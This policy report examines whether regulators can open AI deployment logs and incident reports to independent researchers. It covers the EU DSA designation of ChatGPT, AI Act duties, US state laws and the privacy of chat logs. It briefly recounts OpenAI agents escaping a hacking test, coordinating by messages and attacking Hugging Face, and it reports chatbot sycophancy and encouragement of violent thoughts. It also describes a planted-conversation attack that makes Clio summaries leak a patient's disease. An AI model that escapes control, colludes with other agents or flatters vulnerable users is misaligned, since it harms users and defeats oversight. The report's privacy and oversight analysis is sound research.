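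The exemption could not have produced much evidence about safety. Nuro built far fewer than the 5,000 vehicles allowed, but even the full fleet, at 10,000 miles per vehicle a year, would have covered only 50 million miles a year. US roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so a fleet with an average safety record would be expected to have fewer than one fatal crash a year.

Researchers have learned more from a reporting rule that applies whether or not a vehicle has an exemption. Since 2021 the agency has ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, and it publishes the reports with some details removed. California's permits also produced crash data, and every company that wanted to test there had to have one.

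### Medicare's version

Medicare, the US health programme for older and disabled people, normally pays only for care that it considers "reasonable and necessary". Under a policy it calls coverage with evidence development, it pays for some treatments with promising but incomplete evidence on condition that the patient joins a study or the hospital sends records to a registry. The company's product may already be legal to sell, so the benefit to the company is customers who can afford it.

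In 2005 Medicare extended coverage of implanted defibrillators, which shock the heart out of a dangerous rhythm, to many patients who were at risk of such a rhythm but had never had one. Hospitals had to enter each of these patients in a registry, which the American College of Cardiology later ran with another medical society. Researchers could propose studies using the records.

*Non–Evidence-Based ICD Implantations in the United States* (Al-Khatib, Hellkamp and colleagues, 2011) used them to examine 111,707 patients and found that 22.5% had received a defibrillator outside the circumstances that guidelines supported, for example too soon after a heart attack. Of these patients, 0.57% died in hospital, compared with 0.18% of the others. The patients treated outside the guidelines were sicker to begin with, so the device may not explain the difference. Still, the study showed doctors and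 Medicare how often hospitals were departing from the evidence, which no single manufacturer or hospital could have shown.

This is the only one of the four bargains that clearly gave academics detailed records and produced independent findings. Medicare had two advantages over Utah. Hospitals had a reason to send every record because they wanted to be paid for every patient, and a professional society had already run registries. But the registry held no comparable patients without a defibrillator, so researchers could not use it to tell whether the device had helped the people who received it. Medicare dropped the registry requirement in 2018.

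### Are the volunteers typical?

Data from an exemption describe only the companies that sought and received it, which may be safer than the rest because a careless company has less to gain from inviting the state to inspect its work. Doctronic, for example, made the first approach to Utah, and its co-founder Adam Oskowitz praised the state's officials to Fierce Healthcare for being "data-driven".

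Regulators then select again from among the applicants. Utah's Act requires applicants to show technical expertise, enough money and an effective plan to control the risks. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, outside experts review the proposal, and the office tries to make the product fail before signing anything. For TEMPO, the FDA expects to admit about ten US manufacturers in each of four clinical areas and will screen out devices that could pose a serious risk. These precautions protect patients but make the data less representative.

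Suppose 100 companies want to sell AI systems that renew prescriptions, and each would handle the same number of patients. Twenty are careful and make five dangerous errors per 10,000 renewals. The other 80 make 30. Ten companies join a sandbox, nine of them careful. The error rates per 10,000 would be:

- in the sandbox, (9 × 5 + 1 × 30) / 10 = 7.5
- in the whole industry, (20 × 5 + 80 × 30) / 100 = 25

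If the state relied on the sandbox's figure and opened the market to everyone, it would expect 750 dangerous errors in a million renewals and get 2,500. Collecting more data from the same ten companies would not correct the estimate, because it would only give a more precise error rate for those companies.

The bias could also be in the opposite direction. A company whose AI only drafts a prescription renewal for a doctor to approve may not need an exemption, so a sandbox can attract the riskier products. Companies may also behave better while a regulator is watching. Without some data from companies outside the sandbox, nobody can tell how large these effects are or which is strongest.

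### Control groups and compulsory enrolment

A control group solves part of the problem. In the 1990s surgeons were removing damaged lung tissue from people with severe emphysema, and Medicare did not know whether the operation helped. Medicare stopped paying for the surgery except in a trial, which randomly assigned 1,218 patients to have it or not. In one group with very poor lung function, 16% of those who had surgery died within 30 days, compared with none of those who did not. Overall, surgery did not help people live longer, but it benefited patients with a particular pattern of disease. Medicare then limited coverage to patients likely to benefit.

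Utah could similarly assign some of Doctronic's willing patients to the AI and others to ordinary renewal by a doctor, and compare their health. This would show whether Doctronic's system was safer than the usual process for those patients, but not whether another company's system was equally good, because companies would still choose whether to take part.

Compulsory enrolment deals with that problem more directly. In November 2026 Utah's AI office published draft legislation that would allow some kinds of medical AI to operate only under a mitigation agreement. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), these are systems that act before a clinician has reviewed the decision, or without meaningful review. Checking a sample of decisions would not count as meaningful review, so Doctronic's planned second phase, in which doctors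 would check 10% of cases, would need an agreement under the draft.

If the legislature passes this draft, every company selling such a system in Utah would need an agreement and would have to supply whatever data it required. The agreement would in effect be a licence. The office could still reject weak applicants, but they could not operate in Utah, so the data would describe the companies on the market. The state could draw the wrong conclusion from the data only if it later stopped screening applicants and assumed that new companies would be as safe. The draft has no bill number yet, and the office has described it as "not set in stone".

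### An exemption that every platform already has

Another way to avoid relying on volunteers is to attach the data condition to an exemption that a whole industry already has. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, for example, protects online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. In December 2021 US senators Chris Coons, Rob Portman and Amy Klobuchar released a draft of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would have required large social media platforms to give data to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had approved. A platform that refused would have faced action by the Federal Trade Commission and could have lost some of its immunity under Section 230.

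When senators reintroduced the bill in June 2023, they had removed the link to Section 230 and left enforcement to the commission. Neither version became law. The sponsors don't appear to have explained the change publicly, but the link had problems besides any constitutional ones. A platform that withheld data from a sociologist might have become liable for an unrelated libel by one of its users. Platforms afraid of losing the immunity might also have deleted more of what people wrote. Democrats and Republicans were already arguing over whether Section 230 protected too much harmful speech or too much censorship, so a bill involving it was likely to be drawn into that argument.

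## Does any law already open AI deployment or incident data to researchers?

No law gives researchers a general right to AI companies' logs or incident reports. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closest, because from January 2027 it will let researchers request data about one chatbot, ChatGPT. Newer AI laws require companies to keep records and report serious incidents, but the reports go to governments, which usually have to keep them confidential.

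### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, a category that had contained only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI had declared an average of 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function over the six months to March.

In October 2025 OpenAI declared 120.4 million users, nearly three times the threshold for a very large online search engine, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026). The Commission still had to decide whether a chatbot that writes its own answers can be a search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted a month before ChatGPT's launch. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the DSA's definition, an intermediary service that lets people search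 "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can answer queries by searching the web.

Mast (2026), who studies media regulation in Germany, considers it defensible to treat ChatGPT as a search engine in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, since the definition does not depend on the format of the results and many people use it as one. Mast expects other chatbots with search functions to follow once they have enough users.

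The requirement to be an "intermediary" is harder to meet. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, Marco Bassini of Tilburg University points out that the DSA assumes a service passes on other people's content and stays more or less neutral about it, whereas a chatbot composes much of what it shows. Amazon and Zalando have challenged their designations in court, and OpenAI could do the same, although an appeal would not by itself suspend OpenAI's duties.

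### What researchers will be able to request

Paragraph 12 of Article 40, on publicly accessible data, will give researchers less from ChatGPT than from X, because most conversations are private. The public data is mainly chats that users share by link and customised versions of ChatGPT that they publish. A researcher could also argue that an answer is public if anyone can get it by typing a question, and that OpenAI must therefore let researchers send thousands of questions automatically. The Commission's reasoning about scraping in the X case gives this argument some support, but nobody has yet tested it on a chatbot.

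OpenAI began showing advertisements to European ChatGPT users in August 2026, and it will have to publish an archive of them that anyone can see without applying for access. PPC Land (2026) lists what such an archive must contain, including the advertiser, the text, the targeting and the number of people reached. ChatGPT initially chose advertisements by the topic of the conversation, the user's general location and the type of device. If the archive records topics in enough detail, a researcher could check whether lenders were advertising to people who asked about debt.

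Paragraph 4, which covers non-public data, is more promising. The Commission wrote its examples with social media in mind, but most have a chatbot equivalent. The posts a person saw and responded to would correspond to prompts and answers, the data behind recommendations would correspond to data on how ChatGPT picks and ranks its sources, and moderation records would correspond to records of safety-filter decisions. Researchers could also ask for the results of OpenAI's tests of new features.

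Article 40 of the DSA covers only research on systemic risks and on what companies do about them. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) suggests studying which news sites ChatGPT cites and how this affects the sites' readership. This would qualify, because the DSA names harm to media pluralism as a systemic risk. AlgorithmWatch has asked for data to study a similar question about the AI summaries in Google Search. A study of whether ChatGPT helps office workers write faster probably would not qualify, however useful it might be.

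The designation covers a service, not the model behind it. If a pharmacy builds its own chatbot on an OpenAI model, researchers get no right to the pharmacy's logs. They also get no right to the logs of Anthropic's Claude unless the Commission designates it too.

OpenAI's EU base is in Dublin, so applications will join the queue at the Irish regulator, where no request for non-public data appears to have succeeded by mid-September. Researchers have also struggled with the process in Germany, where PPC Land reports that the coordinator had received eight applications by the end of 2025 and that the applicants withdrew six of them. Slaughter and May (2026) note that OpenAI will also benefit from the DSA's safeguards for confidentiality and trade secrets.

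If OpenAI fails to comply on time, no penalty follows automatically, as Mast points out. The Commission would have to open proceedings, which take a while. The Commission designated the shopping platform Temu in May 2024 and two years later fined it €200 million for a poor risk assessment.

### Conversations without a web search

ChatGPT answers many questions without using its search function. Bassini observes that the Commission counted the users of that function but designated simply "ChatGPT", which leaves open whether the DSA's stricter duties cover the whole service. The Commission had not published the decision when Mast commented on 2 September, and no official clarification appears to have followed by early December.

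The Commission has based designations on part of a service before. It designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messages, as Vermeulen and Lemoine mention. In January 2026 it designated WhatsApp because 51.7 million people used its Channels, which work like public feeds. A designation of ChatGPT could similarly leave out ordinary chat.

But the DSA also requires a company to assess risks from the "related systems" of a designated service, and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function arguably counts as one. They add that even if it doesn't, the model shapes the search answers, so an inquiry into those answers would have to look at how OpenAI trained and designed the model.

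Dividing the service also poses a practical problem. Unless the user asks for a search, ChatGPT decides whether to run one. If someone asks how to register to vote in Lyon, it might search the web, then answer a follow-up question about deadlines without searching. A researcher studying election errors would need both answers, and the second may be more likely to be out of date.

The question matters most for research on mental health. When a teenager tells ChatGPT that life is not worth living, the reply usually involves no web search. The Commission's announcement lists harm to minors and to users' mental well-being among the risks that OpenAI must assess. If only searches count, OpenAI could refuse to supply most of the conversations in which those risks arise. The broader reading therefore fits the law's purpose better, but the Irish regulator, and probably a court, will have to decide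 whether it fits the text.

### Logs and incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications, score people for credit or control a safety function in a medical device. These systems must record events automatically, and both the provider (the company that supplies the system) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it) must keep the logs they control for at least six months (Articles 12, 19 and 26). A general chatbot is not normally high-risk, so the Act does not require OpenAI to log ordinary conversations.

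None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), they will start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system is exempt if its type and model are already on the market by the relevant date, unless its design changes significantly. A bank could therefore buy a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and use it for years without having to keep the logs.

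Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to someone's health, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers normally have 15 days to report, but only 10 after a death and two after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The article has formally applied since August 2026, but the amendments postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the duty seems to bind nobody until December 2027.

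Incident reports under Article 73 of the EU AI Act go to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product safety rules. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system that lets these authorities spot harmful patterns. The Commission also hopes that reporting will build public trust, although the public will not see the reports.

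For some systems, the reports go instead to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models. The 2026 amendments give the office sole charge of AI systems that are themselves very large search engines, which now include ChatGPT. It can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and order it to keep data. But it may use what it collects under these powers only to apply the AI Act. Even officials who enforce the DSA may use the information only if the company agrees.

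Receiving a report is also different from having access to the evidence behind it. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has the logs, prompts and record of the assistant's tool calls, and the company that built the underlying model can examine its training data. An outside regulator starts with only the inputs and outputs, needs both companies to cooperate, and may reach a much less certain conclusion about the cause. Dehghantanha and Homayoun found no standard procedure for model providers to disclose evidence to outsiders.

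### Laws on the most capable models

Since August 2025, a separate part of the AI Act has required companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply and sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Meta refused to sign it.

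Under the code, signatories are also supposed to have independent experts test a model before release, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. After release, they should give some evaluators free access to the model, and should not retaliate against evaluators who publish findings under a responsible disclosure policy. These provisions are closer to independent research than anything else in the EU's AI rules, but evaluators don't see how the public uses the model, and the company sets the criteria for choosing them.

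California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The narrow definition includes a loss of control over a model that results in injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. It would not include a case in which a pharmacy customer is hospitalized after following a chatbot's bad advice about ibuprofen.

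New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

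| Law | Data | Who receives them | Deadline | Confidentiality | Access for researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 40 (ChatGPT) | Public data, and non-public data for approved projects | Researchers | Duties start by January 2027 | Safeguards for privacy, security and trade secrets | Yes, on application |
| EU AI Act, logs of high-risk systems | Automatic records of events | Providers and deployers keep them; authorities can ask for them | Keep for at least six months, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Authorities must protect them | No right of access |
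| EU AI Act, high-risk incidents | Reports of serious incidents | National authority or AI Office | 2 to 15 days | Authorities must protect them | No right of access |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Reports of serious incidents | AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | The office must protect them | No right of access |
| California SB 53 | Reports of critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | Exempt from public-records requests | Yearly anonymised summary |
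| New York RAISE Act | Reports of critical safety incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | At least the state's general exemption for trade secrets | Apparently no right of access |
| Illinois SB 315 | Evidence for an audit | Independent auditor | Yearly, from 2028 | At least the state's general exemption for trade secrets | Apparently no right of access |

### Can anyone ask to see the reports?

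California's SB 53 exempts AI incident reports from the state's Public Records Act, along with developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models, so researchers cannot get either through a public-records request. The Office of Emergency Services may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From January 2027, it must also publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. Researchers may learn from this how many incidents there were, but probably not enough to study any of them.

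The same state has published driverless-car companies' collision reports for years. One reason to treat AI incident reports differently is that a report on how a model evaded its developer's controls could help someone else make it happen again. Companies may also write more candidly if they know competitors and lawyers will not read their reports. These reasons justify removing sensitive details or vetting readers, but they do not justify denying all access to a vetted researcher working in a secure environment.

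The other laws give researchers only slightly stronger grounds to argue for access. New York's and Illinois's freedom of information laws both let agencies withhold trade secrets and commercial information whose release would harm a company. In the EU, anyone can request documents from the Commission, including those of the AI Office, but the Commission can refuse to protect commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Article 78 of the AI Act also requires authorities, and anyone else involved in applying the Act, to keep companies' information confidential. Under *Article 113*, this requirement took effect in August 2025, more than two years before the duties to keep the logs it will protect.

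### Why auditors and government evaluators are different

Several of these laws let outsiders audit AI companies, but an audit is narrower than independent research. An auditor checks whether a company has done what a law or its own policy requires. Under the DSA, OpenAI will have to pay for a yearly audit, give the auditor the necessary data, and publish the report, from which it can first remove confidential information. The auditor cannot use the data to study other questions, such as whether ChatGPT makes lonely people lonelier, or share the data with someone who wants to study them.

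Government evaluators do not depend on the company for fees, but they study the questions the government chooses and must follow its secrecy rules. The AI Office can appoint independent experts to help it monitor compliance, and Article 78 binds them too. In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic made voluntary agreements in 2024 to let a federal institute test their models, and Microsoft, Google and xAI had made similar ones by May 2026, according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026).

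A company may show auditors and government evaluators secrets that it would not show a university, and a regulator can act on a finding within days, while an academic article takes months. But if the auditors or evaluators miss something, nobody else can check the same records.

Outsiders occasionally see the records and publish what they find. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped onto the internet during a test of their hacking abilities and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The first public account described a single system that had strayed while pursuing its goal. Perez describes how two later reports replaced that account, one by OpenAI and one by the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 had joined the attack. METR and Redwood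 probably could not have learned this without OpenAI's records, which none of the laws in the table would have required OpenAI to share with researchers.

### Where a permission already exists

Companies can release most AI systems without permission, so legislatures usually have no licence to which they could attach a data-sharing condition. In the United States, Executive Order 14,409 of June 2026 states that its section on frontier models does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing new models. Perez writes that state AI laws impose duties to report, assess or disclose, but do not give officials the power to halt a system.

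The government has nevertheless held up releases. A week after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored full access on 1 July, after training a new filter to block the safeguard bypass that had worried officials. OpenAI delayed another model at the government's request. In effect, these companies needed permission, but the directive to Anthropic is unpublished and its legal basis unstated. Researchers would find it hard to rely on a data condition imposed in the same way, or even to know it existed.

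Permissions with a clearer legal basis exist for particular uses of AI. The FDA authorises medical devices, California issues permits for driverless cars, and Utah signs agreements that temporarily suspend a rule. In each case, a regulator already handles applications and can refuse something the applicant values, so legislators could add access for researchers as a condition without creating a new licence.

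The EU will have another such permission when its high-risk rules start. Some systems, including AI safety components in products that already need outside certification, will then have to pass an independent assessment before sale. The Commission is responsible for these assessments when the AI Office supervises the system, but it must entrust them to notified bodies, the organisations that EU countries approve to certify products. The assessors will check whether a system meets the Act's requirements. These don't include access for researchers, so legislators would have to amend the Act to add it.

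The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it does not provide commercial permission for general-purpose models in the United States either. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

Three bills in Congress would go further. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so a data-sharing condition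 would fit most naturally there.

Approval before release would come too early for deployment logs, because nobody would have used the model yet. A company could promise access, get its approval and then have little to lose by delaying, just as sponsors of clinical trials have little to lose once an ethics committee has let them start. The bill would need to let a company keep offering the model only as long as it keeps giving researchers access to the data.

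## What could researchers learn from AI logs, and can users be protected?

A duty to give researchers ongoing access to AI logs is worth imposing only if researchers learn something from them and users are not harmed. Several groups have already studied real chatbot conversations, using logs that users donated, public collections, or summaries that a company prepared.

### Conversations that users donated

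*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied the chat histories of 19 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some answered a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a nonprofit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. Their histories contained 391,562 messages, too many to label by hand. The team defined 28 things to look for, such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient, and used one of Google's Gemini models to label every message. They then labelled 560 messages themselves, and the model's labels matched theirs about as closely as their own labels matched one another's.

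More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery or agreement, and 21% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Conversations tended to go on much longer after a message that expressed romantic interest or friendship. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. An outside tester would struggle to reproduce any of this, because many of the logs run to thousands of messages and safeguards may weaken as a conversation gets longer.

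But the team recruited people who reported harm and left out logs that showed no delusions, so the study can't show how common such conversations are, or whether the chatbots caused the delusions or reinforced existing ones. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Moore and colleagues had no way to produce such an estimate, and nobody outside OpenAI can check OpenAI's figure.

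Donated conversations also lack some information that a company's own logs would contain. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 conversations donated by users of two companion apps, Replika and Character.AI. After removing very short conversations and role-play unrelated to the user's real identity, the researchers had 145. On Character.AI, users design the personality they talk to, but the transcripts did not include those settings. If a character encouraged someone to stop seeing friends, the researchers could not tell whether the user had asked for a possessive character or the platform had supplied one.

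WildChat, the public collection of donated conversations, is much larger. According to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), the latest version covers April 2023 to July 2025 and records the model, the time, the user's country and the results of automatic moderation. Anyone can study it without a company's permission. But people who chat on a research site know that strangers may read their conversations, so they probably hold back their most private questions, and few would use the site for confidential work.

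### A company's logs at one remove

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

The researchers wrote questions, such as "What type of guidance is this person asking for?", and Claude answered them for every conversation in the sample. Software grouped similar answers, and the researchers saw only a description of each group and its size, never the conversations themselves.

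The Stanford team found that in more than half of the conversations, people delegated work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves, so this finding could change a regulator's priorities. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time. The Oxford team found, less surprisingly, that users tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed with them.

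The figure of "more than half" rests on Claude's judgement, which is sensitive to how a researcher words the question. Moore and colleagues could check their labels by reading 560 messages, but nobody in the pilot could check Claude's labels this way. The teams first tested their questions on WildChat, and some that worked well there gave misleading categories when Claude applied them to real traffic. Anthropic removed one of the Oxford team's questions for this reason. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) also warns that if a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however minor. A careless study of harms could therefore badly exaggerate them.

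The sample left out everyone who used Claude through an employer's account or another company's product, such as a pharmacy's chatbot.

The teams were free to publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic. The company could review their work only for accuracy, users' privacy, its own confidential information and details that would help people misuse Claude. It edited or withheld between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study and told the researchers why. The platforms' terms for researchers allow much less freedom. But Anthropic chose three teams it already knew and trusted, paid for the computing, and could decline to repeat the exercise. A less friendly team, or one with a question about a pending lawsuit, would have no right to the same treatment.

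### Testing election answers from outside

In September 2026, two months before the US midterm elections, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported a study in which nearly a third of answers about voting from Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were incomplete or outdated. That rate is worrying, but a chatbot may answer a tester differently from a voter.

In 2024 another group of testers found that half of the answers to voters' likely questions were inaccurate. They acknowledged in the Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn’t have all the answers* (2024) that developer interfaces, which connect other companies' software to a model, don't always give the same answers as the chatbots people use. Logs would settle what voters were told, because they contain the public version's actual answers. They would also help with a problem Hsu describes in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections.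 The Answers Can Vary by User*. If a chatbot answers different users differently, a tester with a new account may not see what a regular user sees.

Tests also use different standards. The 2024 testers counted inaccurate answers, while the September 2026 study counted incomplete and outdated ones, so the study's lower rate doesn't show that the chatbots had improved.

Anthropic could count how many people ask such questions, which no outside test can show. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reported that in a one-week sample of 250,000 conversations, 0.51% of US conversations were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. On Election Day the share about elections or voting passed 5%, according to *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). People were much more likely to ask for help deciding when the contest was obscure, such as a judicial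 race or a ballot measure. Testers who knew this might have spent less time on races for governor and more on judicial races.

If a third of these conversations had contained an incomplete or outdated answer about voting, such answers would have appeared in about one in 600 US conversations during the sampled week and about one in 60 on Election Day. The true rate is probably much lower, since many of the conversations were about candidates rather than voting logistics. Researchers could measure the rate directly from the logs, but Anthropic's usage figures don't include it.

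Outside testing can still improve products. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* reports that the organisation's work substantially improved Microsoft Copilot's safeguards against election misinformation in German, but that barriers to data access greatly restricted its research on other chatbots.

### Why deleting names fails

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 customers so that researchers could study them. It had replaced each customer's name with a number. Within days, reporters at the *New York Times* worked out that customer 4417749 was Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. Their clues included her searches for landscapers in Lilburn and for several people called Arnold. They could then see that she had also searched for "numb fingers" and "60 single men". AOL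 withdrew the file, but copies had already spread.

New York City made a different mistake when it released records of about 173 million taxi trips from 2013. The city had turned each taxi's number into a code, but there were so few possible numbers that a programmer, Vijay Pandurangan, could compute the code for every one and look up the matches. The file contained no passengers' names, but Anthony Tockar, then an intern at the data company Neustar, identified some passengers using photographs of celebrities getting into cabs. He matched the taxi and time in a photograph to a trip record, which showed the destination and the fare.

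Blurring times and places protects passengers in taxi records, but would do little to protect people in chat logs, where identifying details are scattered through ordinary sentences. A woman taking warfarin might mention her village and her job in separate messages, and software that deletes names would miss both. She might also describe her sister's miscarriage, which her sister never agreed to share with researchers.

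Companies don't always guard these conversations closely. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan and Vekaria (2026) monitored the web traffic of 20 popular chatbots and found that 17 shared information with at least one outside company. Three sent readable pieces of the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, which records how people use a website. A company that does this can't easily object in principle to a vetted researcher reading the same text in a secure environment, although a second disclosure adds to the risk.

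### Sampling and redaction

The simplest protections are to share only a random sample, so that nobody can be sure a given person is in it, and to have software delete names, addresses and similar details, though the software misses some. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) mentions that WildChat contained sensitive conversations even though its creators had tried to anonymise it. Those conversations are no longer in the collection.

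Software can also delete too much. The *New York Times* and other publishers, who are suing OpenAI for training its models on their articles, accuse the company of letting that happen. They wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their work. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations, and the district judge upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI had objected that almost none of the conversations related to the case. The judges thought that removing identifying details and restricting who could read the logs by court order gave users enough protection.

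Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, reports that the publishers originally asked for 120 million conversations and received 20 million, which were allegedly so heavily redacted that the court called the sample "unusable". The publishers also say that OpenAI told the court that preparing logs would be technically burdensome and risk privacy, when it already had a database of about 78 million anonymised conversations for its own use. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 they asked the judge to punish OpenAI for this and for deleting logs. OpenAI rejects the accusations and says it was protecting its users, according to 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026). In early November the court had not yet ruled on the main copyright question, according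 to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

If the publishers are right, OpenAI had anonymised logs well enough for its own purposes but not for anyone else's. Even if they are wrong, the case shows the danger of letting a company choose the redactions, because it can hand over every record it must share and still redact so much that researchers have nothing to study.

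The EU met the same problem with Google and responded by specifying the redactions itself. The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, requires Google to share search data with rival search engines, including chatbots that search the web. Google's first version of the data left out between 90% and 100% of unique queries, and hardly anyone wanted it. On 16 July 2026 the Commission adopted a decision on how Google must prepare the data. As the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* explains, Google has to:

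- remove account names, exact times and anything else that would readily connect one person's searches
- drop any search that is unusually long or contains a rare term, such as a full name or a street address
- make the remaining details vague enough that each user shares a location, device type and language with a group of at least 1,000

The Commission expects 95% of users to be in groups of at least 29,000. It accepts that some risk remains, so the companies that receive the data must keep it in a closed environment, promise not to identify anyone, and pass an independent audit before they start and every year afterwards. Google had until November 2026 to finish the dataset and has until January 2027 to set a price. Only search engines can receive the data, so the decision does not directly help researchers.

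These rules would have protected Thelma Arnold, whom the reporters found by reading her searches together. They would suit chat logs much less well, because prompts are often long and an answer usually makes sense only alongside earlier messages. If OpenAI dropped long messages and separated the rest from their conversations, researchers could still count popular topics, but they could not observe a user's delusion developing over several weeks.

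### Summaries and how to attack them

A company can instead keep the conversations and release only descriptions of them, as Anthropic did in its pilot. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) introduced the system it used. One model briefly describes each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups similar descriptions and discards the small groups. A more capable model summarises each remaining group, and the summary is checked for private information.

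Annamalai and colleagues attacked a copy of this system. They wrote realistic medical conversations for invented patients and mixed them with real conversations from WildChat. Their attacker knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the patient's disease. The attacker planted conversations likely to be grouped with the patient's, containing text designed to make the summary reveal the disease.

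When the copy ran on Claude models, the attacker could name the disease in 17% of cases and was right every time. When it ran on Qwen, a Chinese family of models, the attacker could name the disease in 65% of cases and made very few mistakes. The attack became weaker as the number of conversations grew. Against the Claude version, an attacker who knew five symptoms succeeded in 26% of cases among 1,000 conversations and 2% among 100,000. The system's own final check did not reliably catch the leaks.

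Anthropic had commissioned its own audit, in which researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results. They could not, although they recognised one popular piece of software from the description of a group. But they worked only from what Anthropic was about to publish. The company had also considered the risk that attackers would plant conversations, and judged it too remote because an outsider would not know a study's dates or questions in advance. Annamalai and colleagues reply that if the system is opened to more researchers, some people will know a study's design, and they or their acquaintances will have a reason to plant conversations.

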